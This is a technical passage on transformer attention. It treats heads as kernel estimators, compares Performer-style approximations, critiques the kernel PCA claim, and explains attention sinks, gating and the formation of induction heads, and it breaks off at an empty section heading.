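A softmax head averages values with weights from a kernel, which makes it a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) traces this estimator to two papers from 1964. In *Transformer Dissection*, Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) wrote the kernel as a function of the tokens, k(x, y) = exp(W_Q x · W_K y / √D), where x is the current token and y is a token that x can attend to. This kernel gives the estimator the same formula as the softmax head.

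In statistics, however, the labels are data, and the estimator is used to recover the function behind them. A head computes its own "labels", the value vectors, from the same tokens it compares. Theorems about how well the estimator recovers a function therefore apply only where there is a true function to recover, as in the toy classifiers. Their prompts contained real labels, and one could read their kernel width from the trained weights.

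The identity lets one test the effect of the kernel by changing it and leaving everything else alone. Tsai and colleagues did this in a German–English translation model and a language model trained on Wikipedia text. They also tried each kernel with a single matrix for both W_Q and W_K. The table gives BLEU (a translation score, higher is better) and perplexity (a measure of next-token error, lower is better).

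| Kernel | BLEU, separate matrices | BLEU, shared matrix | Perplexity, separate matrices | Perplexity, shared matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential (softmax) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

The paper attributes the linear kernel's failure to its negative weights. This kernel still divides by the sum of the weights, which can be close to zero when positive and negative weights cancel. The linear heads in the regression experiments also had negative weights but did not divide by their sum, so this result is not evidence against them.

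### Separate key and query matrices

The similarity of token x to token y is exp(xᵀW_QᵀW_K y), leaving out the √D. Swapping x and y changes this value unless W_QᵀW_K is symmetric. For example, if x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1) and the only nonzero entry of W_QᵀW_K is a 3 in the top right, the exponent is 3 for x to y and 0 for y to x. A head can use this asymmetry to let a pronoun attend to a name without the name attending to the pronoun.

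Classical kernel theory requires a kernel to be symmetric and positive semi-definite, meaning that for any set of points, the matrix of pairwise similarities (the Gram matrix) is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Such a kernel has a single feature map φ with k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), and its Gram matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors. The function exp(q·k) meets both conditions when q and k are computed from their inputs in the same way. But a head computes q as W_Q x and k as W_K y, which amounts to using two feature maps, φ(W_Q x) and φ(W_K y).

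The weighted average still works, because it only needs non-negative weights. Any argument that relies on eigenvectors of the token similarities fails, or at least has to use singular vectors instead, with one set for queries and another for keys. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use "kernel" more loosely than the rigorous definition allows.

A shared matrix W would restore the symmetry, but it would also restrict the scores. A token x would score itself at ‖Wx‖² and another token y at no more than ‖Wx‖‖Wy‖, so if all these vectors have the same length, no other token can score higher than the current one. In the table, the shared matrix barely worsens performance. In the language model, it applied only to the content part of the score, and the part that depends on position stayed asymmetric. But Tsai and colleagues also built a variant with symmetric kernels for both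 parts, and its perplexity was 24.28, against 24.10 for the asymmetric original. That variant was still directional because the causal mask prevented tokens from attending to later ones.

A new model can apparently work without asymmetric similarities. This finding is about the model's outputs, and it does not show that the symmetric theory describes existing models whose query and key matrices differ.

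### Truncating the power series

Cutting off the exponential kernel's power series after the quadratic term, so that 1 + s + s²/2 replaces exp(s), makes its infinite feature map finite. For a head with D = 64, the map then has 2,145 features: the constant 1, the 64 entries of the vector and the 64·65/2 = 2,080 distinct products of two entries. The running matrix S grows from 4,096 entries to about 137,000.

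The truncated series works well for small scores. It is 8% too low at a score of 1, and at a score of 5 it gives 18.5, where the exponential gives 148. The quadratic also rises as scores fall below −1, so a token with a score of −5 gets the same weight as a token with a score of 3.

At the average score gap in the Gemma models, about 5.7, softmax should give the top token about 300 times the weight of the bottom one. If the scores lie evenly on either side of zero, the truncated series gives the top token only 3.6 times the weight. More terms help, and Mongaras and Larson found that ten powers were enough to match softmax. But for a 64-dimensional head, a feature map with all products of up to ten entries has about 700 billion features.

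### Random features and strongly matched pairs

Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, sample the infinite map instead of truncating it. Their model, the Performer, draws m random vectors ωᵢ from a standard Gaussian and uses the features

φᵢ(x) = exp(ωᵢ·x − ‖x‖²/2) / √m

where x is a query or a key. (Dividing both by the fourth root of D beforehand takes care of the √D.) For a Gaussian ω, the average of exp(ω·z) is exp(‖z‖²/2). With z = q + k, the exponent is ‖q‖²/2 + ‖k‖²/2 + q·k, and the subtracted terms in the features cancel the first two parts. The average of φ(q)·φ(k) over the random draws is therefore exactly exp(q·k).

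To find the error, write X for the estimate from a single random vector:

X = exp(ω·(q + k) − ‖q‖²/2 − ‖k‖²/2)

Applying the same Gaussian formula to X² gives

E[X²] = exp(2‖q + k‖² − ‖q‖² − ‖k‖²)

(E[X])² = exp(‖q + k‖² − ‖q‖² − ‖k‖²)

The first is exp(‖q + k‖²) times the second. Averaging m independent draws divides the variance by m, so the variance relative to the square of the true value is

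(exp(‖q + k‖²) − 1) / m

which agrees with the mean squared error that Choromanski and colleagues prove. Since ‖q + k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² + 2q·k, the relative error grows with the score when lengths are fixed. The table shows what this means for a query and keys with a squared length of 3, whose scores span a gap of 6, close to the Gemma average.

| Direction of the key | Score | True weight before division | Relative error with 256 features | Features for 10% error |
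| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the query | 3 | 20.1 | 25 times the true value | 16 million |
| At right angles | 0 | 1 | 1.25 times the true value | 40,000 |
| Opposite | −3 | 0.05 | none | 1 |

A typical draw is even less informative than these figures suggest. For the opposite key, X is always exp(−3), or about 0.05. For the matching key, this same value is the median of X, so half of all random vectors give the matching key a smaller weight than the opposite key. The matching key's high average comes from rare vectors that have a large positive component along q + k. The estimate is worst for the pairs that a sharp head depends on.

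Some of the error cancels when the head divides by the sum, because all keys share the same random vectors. If all the keys were identical, the error would cancel completely. It cancels much less when one key matches the query and the others don't, since the rare large draws then mainly affect that key.

Earlier random features used sines and cosines, which give an exact estimate when q = k and the worst estimate when q and k point in opposite directions. Choromanski and colleagues rejected them because most tokens match a given query poorly, which is where the error is large, and because features with both signs can make the estimated denominator negative. In their experiments, training with such features became unstable or failed. Positive features avoid this by shifting the error to strong matches.

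"Rethinking Attention with Performers" also reports moving the weights of a trained language model into a Performer. Next-token accuracy was 7% before any further training, and it recovered within a small fraction of the original number of training steps. The paper attributes the initial drop to small errors that grow through the layers. The recovery shows that a network can adapt to approximate heads, but the adapted heads may no longer work as the original ones did. Equal accuracy is also weak evidence that a kernel approximates softmax well. On protein sequences, the Performer matched exact softmax, but a version with ReLU features that did not try to approximate softmax did better than both.

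Later designs reduce the error. The Performer's features have no upper bound, which rules out some standard guarantees. *Chefs' Random Tables* (2022) replaces them with bounded positive features and proves that the approximation converges uniformly. *FAVOR#* (Likhosherstov, Liu and colleagues, 2023) chooses the features' parameters to minimise the variance and reports reductions by a factor of e¹⁰ (about 22,000) and more. If a reduction of that size applied to the matched pair in the table, reaching 10% error would take about 740 features, which is feasible but still more than ten times the dimension of a typical key. Another approach trains a feature map to imitate softmax on real text, so the map only has to work for the queries and keys that occur there.

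### The kernel PCA claim

Teo and Nguyen (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, claim that a trained softmax head performs kernel principal component analysis (PCA) on its keys, using the exponential kernel. PCA finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and describes each vector by its projections onto them. Kernel PCA does the same after applying a feature map. In their account, each entry of the head's output is the query's projection onto one principal component.

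Their derivation starts from the feature map ϕ of the exponential kernel and rescales it:

φ(x) = ϕ(x)/g(x), with g(x) = Σⱼ exp(x·kⱼ/√D)

They then centre the mapped keys by subtracting their average. Each principal component is a weighted sum of the centred keys, and its coefficients a_d1, …, a_dN form an eigenvector of the centred keys' Gram matrix. Projecting a query onto component d gives

φ(q)·u_d = Σⱼ [exp(q·kⱼ/√D) / g(q)] v_dj

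v_dj = (a_dj − ā_d) / g(kⱼ)

where ā_d is the average of the coefficients. The expression in square brackets is the softmax weight. So if entry d of every value vector equals v_dj, the head's output is a kernel PCA projection.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on that condition. Teo and Nguyen add in the theorem that the condition on the values "can be relaxed" by letting the model learn them. The formula is then the ordinary softmax head again, with no particular connection to principal components, so the claim needs evidence that training brings the values close to v_dj. They argue that it does, concede that they cannot prove it, and offer two measurements on ViT-tiny, a small image classifier.

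The claim is open to doubt even before any measurement, because a head computes each value as W_V xⱼ, from one token and a fixed matrix, whereas the eigenvector coefficients depend on every key in the input. In the first layer, the same image patch in the same position always has the same value vector, but its coefficients change whenever the rest of the image changes. In a causal language model, each new token adds a key and changes the eigenvectors, while earlier tokens keep their values. A fixed W_V could therefore at best approximate the right coefficients.

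### Checking the values in trained models

Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, ran 100 images through each of ten trained vision transformers, which had 1,140 heads in total. For each head and image, they computed the kernel PCA values from the keys and compared them with the head's actual values. None of the 114,000 comparisons matched to within about 0.001 per entry.

They acknowledge that this criterion is very strict, so they also used three looser ones. The first was the cosine similarity between corresponding columns, and the second was the same measure after an algorithm had paired the columns in the most favourable way. The third was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between tokens in two matrices and equals 1 if the matrices agree up to rotation and scale.

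| Measure | Ten vision transformers | Nine language encoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine, columns in order | 0.09–0.15 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Cosine, best pairing | 0.29–0.32 | 0.21–0.57 |
| Linear CKA | 0.05–0.11 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Kernel CKA | 0.25–0.32 | 0.28–0.45 |

The cosine comparison is open to two objections. The first is that the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and flipped columns lower the average. A perfect match with half of its columns flipped would average about 0 with the columns in order, though still about 0.5 under the best pairing. The second, more serious objection is that the output matrix W_O can undo any rotation of the value vectors, so training does not favor putting one principal component in each column. Linear CKA ignores such rotations, so its low scores are the strongest evidence against the claim.

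Sarıtaş and Yıldız give no scores for random or untrained values, so it is unclear whether a cosine of 0.3, or the 0.57 of one small language encoder, is better than chance. By a rough calculation, two unrelated Gaussian matrices with 197 rows and 64 columns, the size of these heads' value matrices, would have a linear CKA of about 0.25. Real value matrices vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the score expected by chance, but a score of 0.11 is still not evidence of a partial match.

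### The falling projection error and the eigenvalues

Teo and Nguyen first measured the projection error, the average of ‖φ(q)‖² − ‖h‖², where h is the head's output. PCA minimises this error, and it fell as ViT-tiny trained. Sarıtaş and Yıldız found that Teo and Nguyen had plotted the logarithm of the error without saying so, and had left a scaling factor out of their code, which inflated ‖φ(q)‖² enormously. With the factor restored, ‖φ(q)‖² was around 0.001 and ‖h‖² was roughly a thousand times as large. The gap narrowed during training because the outputs shrank. A projection onto orthonormal directions cannot be longer than the original vector, so these outputs cannot be the projections of φ(q) that the error formula requires.

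For the second measurement, Teo and Nguyen calculated the coefficients that the trained values would imply. They multiplied each coefficient vector by the Gram matrix and divided the result by the original vector, entry by entry. For a true eigenvector, this ratio is the same at every token. The differences between the ratios were almost zero and much smaller than the eigenvalues, whose average they reported as 40.

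Sarıtaş and Yıldız could not reproduce those eigenvalues. Theirs averaged between 0.00003 and 0.00007, and when eigenvalues are that small, the ratios barely differ even for many vectors that are not eigenvectors. To demonstrate this, they added noise to the true eigenvectors. The absolute differences still looked negligible, and only the relative errors showed that the noisy vectors were not eigenvectors.

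The paper's definitions support the smaller values. Because g(kⱼ) includes exp(kⱼ·kⱼ/√D), no diagonal entry of the Gram matrix can exceed 1 before centring, and centring only lowers the sum of the diagonal. For an image of 197 tokens, the eigenvalues therefore add up to at most 197, whereas 64 eigenvalues averaging 40 would add up to about 2,560.

Working backwards also requires inverting the matrix that subtracts the average from a vector. This matrix has no inverse, because it maps every constant vector to zero. Numerical software may still return a result, and if rounding errors make that result almost constant across tokens, the ratios will be close to zero whatever the values are. Sarıtaş and Yıldız avoided the inversion by working forwards from the keys, which they list as a limitation because it tests the claim in only one direction.

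They name two further limitations. They measured the projection error through squared lengths, as Teo and Nguyen had, because the full formula would require trying every assignment of 64 components to 64 output entries. They also had to standardise the keys in some models to get stable eigenvalues. They call the effect of standardising negligible, which is generous, because the largest eigenvalue in one model was five times as high without it, though still only about 0.001. They did not test decoder models such as GPT, where the causal mask makes the claim less plausible.

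Sarıtaş and Yıldız presented their study at a student research workshop in July 2025. Teo and Nguyen had last revised their paper in October 2024, and no published reply from them is known. The critique does not address Teo and Nguyen's practical proposal, a modified attention layer designed to be more robust to corrupted inputs. The layer may well work, but its success would not show that ordinary heads perform kernel PCA.

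Attention can be rewritten as a kernel formula even when its weights are random, so the rewriting is not evidence that training finds the weights the formula would need. The dual form behind the claim about GPT models also holds for random weights. In the regression experiments with linear heads, by contrast, von Oswald and colleagues compared trained weights with constructed ones and found that they agreed.

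Sarıtaş and Yıldız contrast the kernel PCA claim with work by Chen and colleagues from 2023, who describe attention through the singular vectors of an asymmetric kernel matrix. This description properly handles the separate query and key matrices. Chen and colleagues do not assume that ordinary training will align a head with those singular vectors, so they add a term to the training loss that rewards alignment.

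## Attention sinks and the rule that weights sum to one

In many heads of trained language models, most of the attention weight goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They found them while trying to run models on very long texts by keeping only the keys and values of the 1,024 most recent tokens. Llama-2-13B then failed, with a perplexity of 5,158 on a book. Keeping the first four tokens along with the 1,020 most recent ones lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the meaning of the first tokens hardly mattered.

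Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token's weight, averaged over all positions, exceeds 0.3. On texts of 64 tokens, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a sink by this measure, as did 92% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Random token sequences produced nearly as many sinks in the Llama models.

### How a head writes nothing

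Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the normalization in softmax. A head that responds to a rare pattern has nothing useful to add at most positions, but its weights must still sum to one.

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 2, 3 and 4, and the query is orthogonal to all three keys. Every score is then zero. A raw linear head outputs 0, while a softmax head gives each token a weight of 1/3 and outputs 3. Other scores would not help, because the softmax output always lies between 2 and 4. Now add a first token with a value of 0.1 and raise its score:

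| Score of the first token | Weight on the first token | Softmax output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.10 |

The head can now write almost nothing, but only by attending almost entirely to the first token. The values could also cancel if they had different signs, but the scores would have to balance them exactly for each new text.

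Trained models have the features that this explanation requires. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are short too, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which makes the scores high. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, a marker at the beginning of every text. In this head, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

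Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first token usually becomes the sink because every later position can attend to it. But when Gu and colleagues trained small models on texts with the same token always in second or third place, the sink moved to that token.

A sink also needs a larger score lead as the text gets longer. At the average score gap in Gemma, one token can receive up to 83% of the weight among 64 tokens, but at most about 7% among 4,000. This may be why Gu and colleagues found fewer sinks in longer texts.

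### Changing only the attention function

Gu and colleagues tested the role of the division by training language models that differed only in how they computed attention weights. Each model had about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. One alternative to softmax was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns each score s into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores.

| Similarity of query and key | Divided by the sum | Heads with a sink | Loss |
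| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential (softmax) | yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid of the score | yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid of the score | no | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| elu + 1 of the score | no | 0.80% | 3.69 |
| elu + 1 as a feature map | yes | 53.65% | 4.19 |
| Raw dot product | no | 0.00% | 3.99 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights are divided by their sum, and only the model with the division has sinks. The kernelized head of Katharopoulos and colleagues (fifth row) has the most sinks, even though it does not use an exponential of the score. The raw linear head has none. This is unlikely to be because its model predicts text less well than the softmax model, since the kernelized model predicts even worse.

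The result also held in models with 1 billion parameters. Replacing softmax with unnormalized sigmoid weights reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.11% to 2.46% and raised the loss only from 3.07 to 3.10.

Gu and colleagues had to rescale weights that did not sum to one before applying their measure. After rescaling, a head that gives every token a tiny weight looks the same as one that attends broadly. In softmax models, the first token's residual-stream vector becomes far longer than the others, which did not happen in the models without sinks. This comparison does not depend on rescaling.

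Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks come "at least partially" from the division. Their other experiments support that qualification, because training settings also strongly affect how many heads develop a sink. With a quarter of the learning rate and four times as many steps, the share of heads with a sink in a softmax model fell from 18.18% to 6.29%, while the loss improved to 3.67. Stronger weight decay raised the share to 41.08%. So a small softmax model can predict well with few sinks, even though the division makes them useful.

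### Empty slots and gates

If heads use the first token only to hold unneeded weight, an artificial slot should work as well. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra slot with a learned key and a value fixed at zero. The slot became the sink in 73% of heads, no head had a sink on the first token, and the loss barely changed. When they instead fixed the slot's value at a vector of length 20, only 1.5% of heads used the slot as a sink and 26% used the first token.

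An earlier test by Xiao and colleagues seems to contradict this. They trained a 160-million-parameter model with 1 added to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to adding an extra token whose key and value are both zero. The model still depended on the first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 with only recent tokens and 19.90 when they restored the first token.

A short proof in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) suggests an explanation. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials over the real tokens, and let the extra slot have score b and value zero. The weight on token j is then

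exp(sⱼ) / (Z + exp(b)) = aⱼ · Z / (Z + exp(b)) = aⱼ · sigmoid(ln Z − b)

where aⱼ is the ordinary softmax weight. The slot therefore acts as a gate that multiplies the head's whole output. Adding 1 to the denominator corresponds to b = 0. With 1,000 tokens that all score zero, this gate stays 99.9% open, and closing it to 1% requires every score to fall to about −11.5. The slot that Gu and colleagues used has a learned key, so its score can rise whenever the query calls for silence. That is probably why their slot replaced the first token and the fixed one did not, although the two teams also trained different models.

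In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested explicit gates at a larger scale. They kept the softmax and multiplied each head's output by a sigmoid gate computed from the vector at the current position. The table gives the average weight on the first token in their models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token.

| Gate | Average weight on the first token |
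| --- | --- |
| None | 46.7% |
| On each entry of a head's output | 4.8% |
| One number for a head's whole output | 7.3% |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% |
| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% |

The weights in all these models still sum to one. Sinks nearly disappear only when each head has another way to write nothing at a given position. The constraint therefore matters because an ordinary softmax head has no such alternative. A gate that cannot go below one half leaves the sinks almost unchanged. A gate on the value vectors depends on the attended token, not the query, so it cannot turn a head off at one position and leave it on at the next. Qiu and colleagues write that the shared gate and the value gate do not reduce attention to the first token, but their own figures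 show that it fell by about a third.

The best gate also lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. This improvement may not come from having fewer sinks, because gates also add a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices, and Qiu and colleagues found that other nonlinear steps there helped too.

### When a sink is necessary

These experiments show what training tends to produce, but they leave open whether a softmax model could do the same work without sinks. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that a softmax model with a single head per layer needs sinks for one task. Each sequence in the task has a start token, one trigger token and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token. At every other position, it must output zero.

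The first two positions show the main idea of the proof. At the first, the head can only attend to the start token, and since the target is zero, that token's value (after the output matrix) must be zero. At the second, the output is therefore the second token's weight times its value. If this token is not the trigger, either its weight or its value must be close to zero. The values of ordinary tokens cannot be close to zero, because the average at the trigger depends on their content. So the weight must be close to zero, and the start token receives the rest.

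Ran-Milo extends the argument to later positions. As the worst-case error of a one-layer model goes to zero, the weight on the start token approaches one at all non-trigger positions, with probability as close to one as desired. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some non-trigger position. It also leaves out MLPs and the residual stream.

The proof applies to any attention whose weights sum to at least a positive constant, with or without the exponential, provided that adding a token never raises the weight of another. Kernelized heads meet both conditions. A head that applies ReLU to each score and divides by the number of tokens, not counting the start token, can solve the task exactly with no weight on the start token. Ran-Milo's construction gives every token other than the start token the same positive score at the trigger, and sets all scores to zero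 elsewhere. ReLU leaves these scores unchanged, so a linear head with the same divisor also solves the task.

A second softmax head in the layer also removes the need for a sink at non-trigger positions. One head can average all tokens except the start token at every position. The other can compute the same average at non-trigger positions but attend to the start token at the trigger. If their output matrices have opposite signs, the two outputs cancel everywhere except at the trigger, much like the opposed pairs in regression. When Ran-Milo trained a model with two layers and two heads per layer on sequences of 16 tokens, every head developed a strong sink, so the model did not learn this solution. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head had no sink.

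It is uncertain how many heads in language models perform such a task. The apostrophe head in Gemma performs a very similar one. Ran-Milo also cites a head in Llama-2-7B that Guo and colleagues described in 2024. That head is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks by their benefit to the whole network. If attention layers mix too much information between positions, the vectors at those positions become hard to tell apart. Heads that attend to a sink add little to this mixing. The researchers changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the layers. It spread much further when they removed the start token.

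If this account is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads gave the start token an average weight above 0.8 at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text cut to different lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at greater lengths.

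The experiment on text length is the better evidence, because the Llama models may differ in training settings that also affect sinks. The effect of removing the start token from Gemma is hard to interpret, since a model that has always had this token may fail without it for many reasons. In one of the small models trained with a fixed start token, removing that token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

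Sinks also form in Ran-Milo's one-layer models, where no later layer can mix the result again, so avoiding excessive mixing cannot be their only cause. But the two explanations are compatible, because the sum-to-one rule explains why a silent head needs a sink, and the danger of excessive mixing may explain why deep models keep so many heads silent.

### What the weights show about information

Raw linear heads give no reason to expect attention sinks, and the trained linear model develops none. Experiments by Gu and colleagues show that a kernelized stand-in does develop them. The division that makes the weights sum to one therefore matters more for sinks than the exponential does.

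Sinks also make attention weights a poor guide to where a head gets its information, because a token's contribution depends on its value vector too. If the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.09. Another token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 4 has a contribution of length 0.4, more than four times as long.

If every text begins with the same start token, that token's value vector carries no information about the text. Causal masking prevents the first position from attending to anything else, so its vectors in every layer are the same for all texts. The attention weight on the start token can still be informative, because it varies with the query. In the apostrophe head, a low weight on the start token indicates that the head has matched its pattern.

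Deleting the first token can instead make its content seem more important than it is. Llama-2-13B failed without its first four tokens, but with line breaks in their place it performed almost as well as with the originals. Deletion moves the tokens' attention weight onto other tokens and so changes the output of every affected head. To measure what a sink token itself contributes, one can set its value vector to zero and leave the attention weights unchanged.

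## Induction heads: how they form and what the MLPs add

Some attention heads attend to the first token of a text until the current token repeats an earlier one. They then attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raise the model's predicted probability that it comes next. If "The Dursleys" has appeared once and its opening tokens appear again, such a head helps predict the rest of the name. Elhage and colleagues named these induction heads and worked out their mechanism in a two-layer attention-only transformer, which keeps the softmax but has no MLPs or layer normalisation.

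Language models with MLPs also contain induction heads, so researchers could check how much of the explanation developed for attention-only models still holds in them. Other researchers have compared how linear and softmax heads learn the first half of the induction circuit.

### Two heads that complete "A B … A"

An induction head needs a head in an earlier layer to add information about the preceding A to the vector at B's position. The induction head's score for a token depends only on the vectors at the current and attended positions, and before the first layer the vector at B's position contains no information about the A before it.

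Suppose a model is given a start token followed by A B C A and must predict the next token. Let e_A be the embedding of A, the vector that the model looks up for this token. In the first layer, a copy head attends from each position to the one before it. Its QK matrix compares only the positions, not the tokens at them. Its OV matrix writes the attended token's embedding into a separate part of the residual stream, as a vector called p_A when the token is A. B's position then holds e_B + p_A.

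In the second layer, the induction head's QK matrix compares the e part of the query with the p part of each key. If both come from the same token, the score is a large number, here 5. Otherwise, it is zero.

| Position | Token | Vector after the first layer | Score from the second A | Softmax weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | start | e_start + p_start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | e_A + p_start | 0 | 0.007 |
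| 2 | B | e_B + p_A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | e_C + p_B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | e_A + p_C | 0 | 0.007 |

The induction head's OV matrix reads the e part of the attended vector, here e_B, and writes a vector that raises B's logit. Thus A affects only the score at position 2, and B affects only the output. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the second head computes its keys from what the first head wrote.

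A linear head with the same matrices would also retrieve B if all embeddings were orthogonal. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a typical head compares them in about 64 dimensions, where two random unit vectors have a dot product of about 0.125 in magnitude. In a linear head, the overlaps from 1,000 other tokens add up to noise about four times as large as B's contribution. A softmax head that multiplies the same dot products by 10 still gives B about 91% of its weight.

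### Reading the circuit from the weights

Without MLPs and layer normalisation, the vector that enters the second layer is exactly the embedding plus the outputs of the first-layer heads. One can therefore multiply the matrices along any path through the model. With W_E for the embedding matrix and superscripts for the layers, the part of the second head's score that depends on the copied token comes from the matrix

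W_Eᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E

This matrix has a row for every possible current token and a column for every possible preceding token. If the head matches equal tokens, its diagonal entries should be large and positive. The effect on the logits comes from a second table of the same size,

W_U W_OV² W_E

where W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. Its diagonal should also be positive, so that attending to a token makes the same token more likely.

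The tables are too big to inspect entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves has mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random one has about as many negative as positive. All the induction heads in their model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. They had first noticed these heads because the heads' keys depended strongly on the copy head, but that dependence could have been negative, so the eigenvalue test could have failed. They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help, and the heads attended to the predicted positions.

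A matrix with positive eigenvalues copies on average, but it may not copy every token. Software bugs can also distort a reading of the weights. Because of a bug in a linear algebra library, Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads drew on a single first-layer head. The basic circuit held up, but in the corrected figure two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

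An MLP between the two attention layers would add a nonlinear function of the whole vector, which can't be folded into a product of weight matrices. Layer normalisation would divide each vector by a length that depends on its context. The MLPs matter more because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also use MLP outputs, so Elhage and colleagues expected that, without understanding the MLPs, one could understand less than the remaining third of the parameters.

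### Restoring the MLPs and the scale

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 language models through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the large ones had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers could no longer read the weights in the models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit.

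"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

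Two things can happen together because something else causes both, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. In one experiment, they let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

kⱼ → σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here σ is the sigmoid function and α is a number that the head learns. The blended keys supply what a copy head would otherwise have to provide, so one layer should be enough to learn from context. One-layer models with blended keys did learn from context, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual. Another experiment removed single heads from small trained models. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually increased in-context learning, since the model then had more left to gain from context.

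Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for two claims, one modest and one ambitious.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

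The grades fall as the models become more realistic, and the kind of evidence also changes. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from the large models, because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than model size. The evidence for the ambitious claim in these models is therefore limited to timing and resemblance. The most serious alternative, which they raise themselves, is that a large model has room for many other pairs of heads that work together. If all such pairs form in the same window, induction heads may account for only a minority of the improvement.

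The measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, is also a weak guide to whether small and large models use the same mechanism. It is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, which Olsson and colleagues take as a sign that they do. But most of the large models' advantage arises within the first ten tokens, which the measure excludes, so it would miss a second mechanism that worked mainly on those tokens.

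Individual heads in the largest model give more direct evidence. One head, which met the definition on random tokens, also attended from a sentence to the matching words of its translation in another language. Another sorted made-up lines of text by their pattern, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right pattern. These heads seem to match similar meanings, while heads in the small models matched identical tokens. But they are selected examples, so they do not show how much such heads contribute overall.

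The translation head shows what we can miss by studying a single head alone. It scored 0.85 for attending to the right place but only 0.20 for raising the attended token's logit, where a head that copies literally scored 0.89. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further, which only later heads could do in an attention-only model.

The behavioural definition also covers heads with different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a second circuit in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. In the sequence A B C A, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head's query then shifts this by one and attends to position 2, which holds B. Because the copied information enters through the query instead of the key, a search for copy heads that feed into keys would miss this circuit.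 The circuit arises from the way GPT-2 represents positions, not from its MLPs. As stand-ins, the small models therefore showed what induction heads do but only one of the ways they do it.

### What the first MLP does to a weight-based reading

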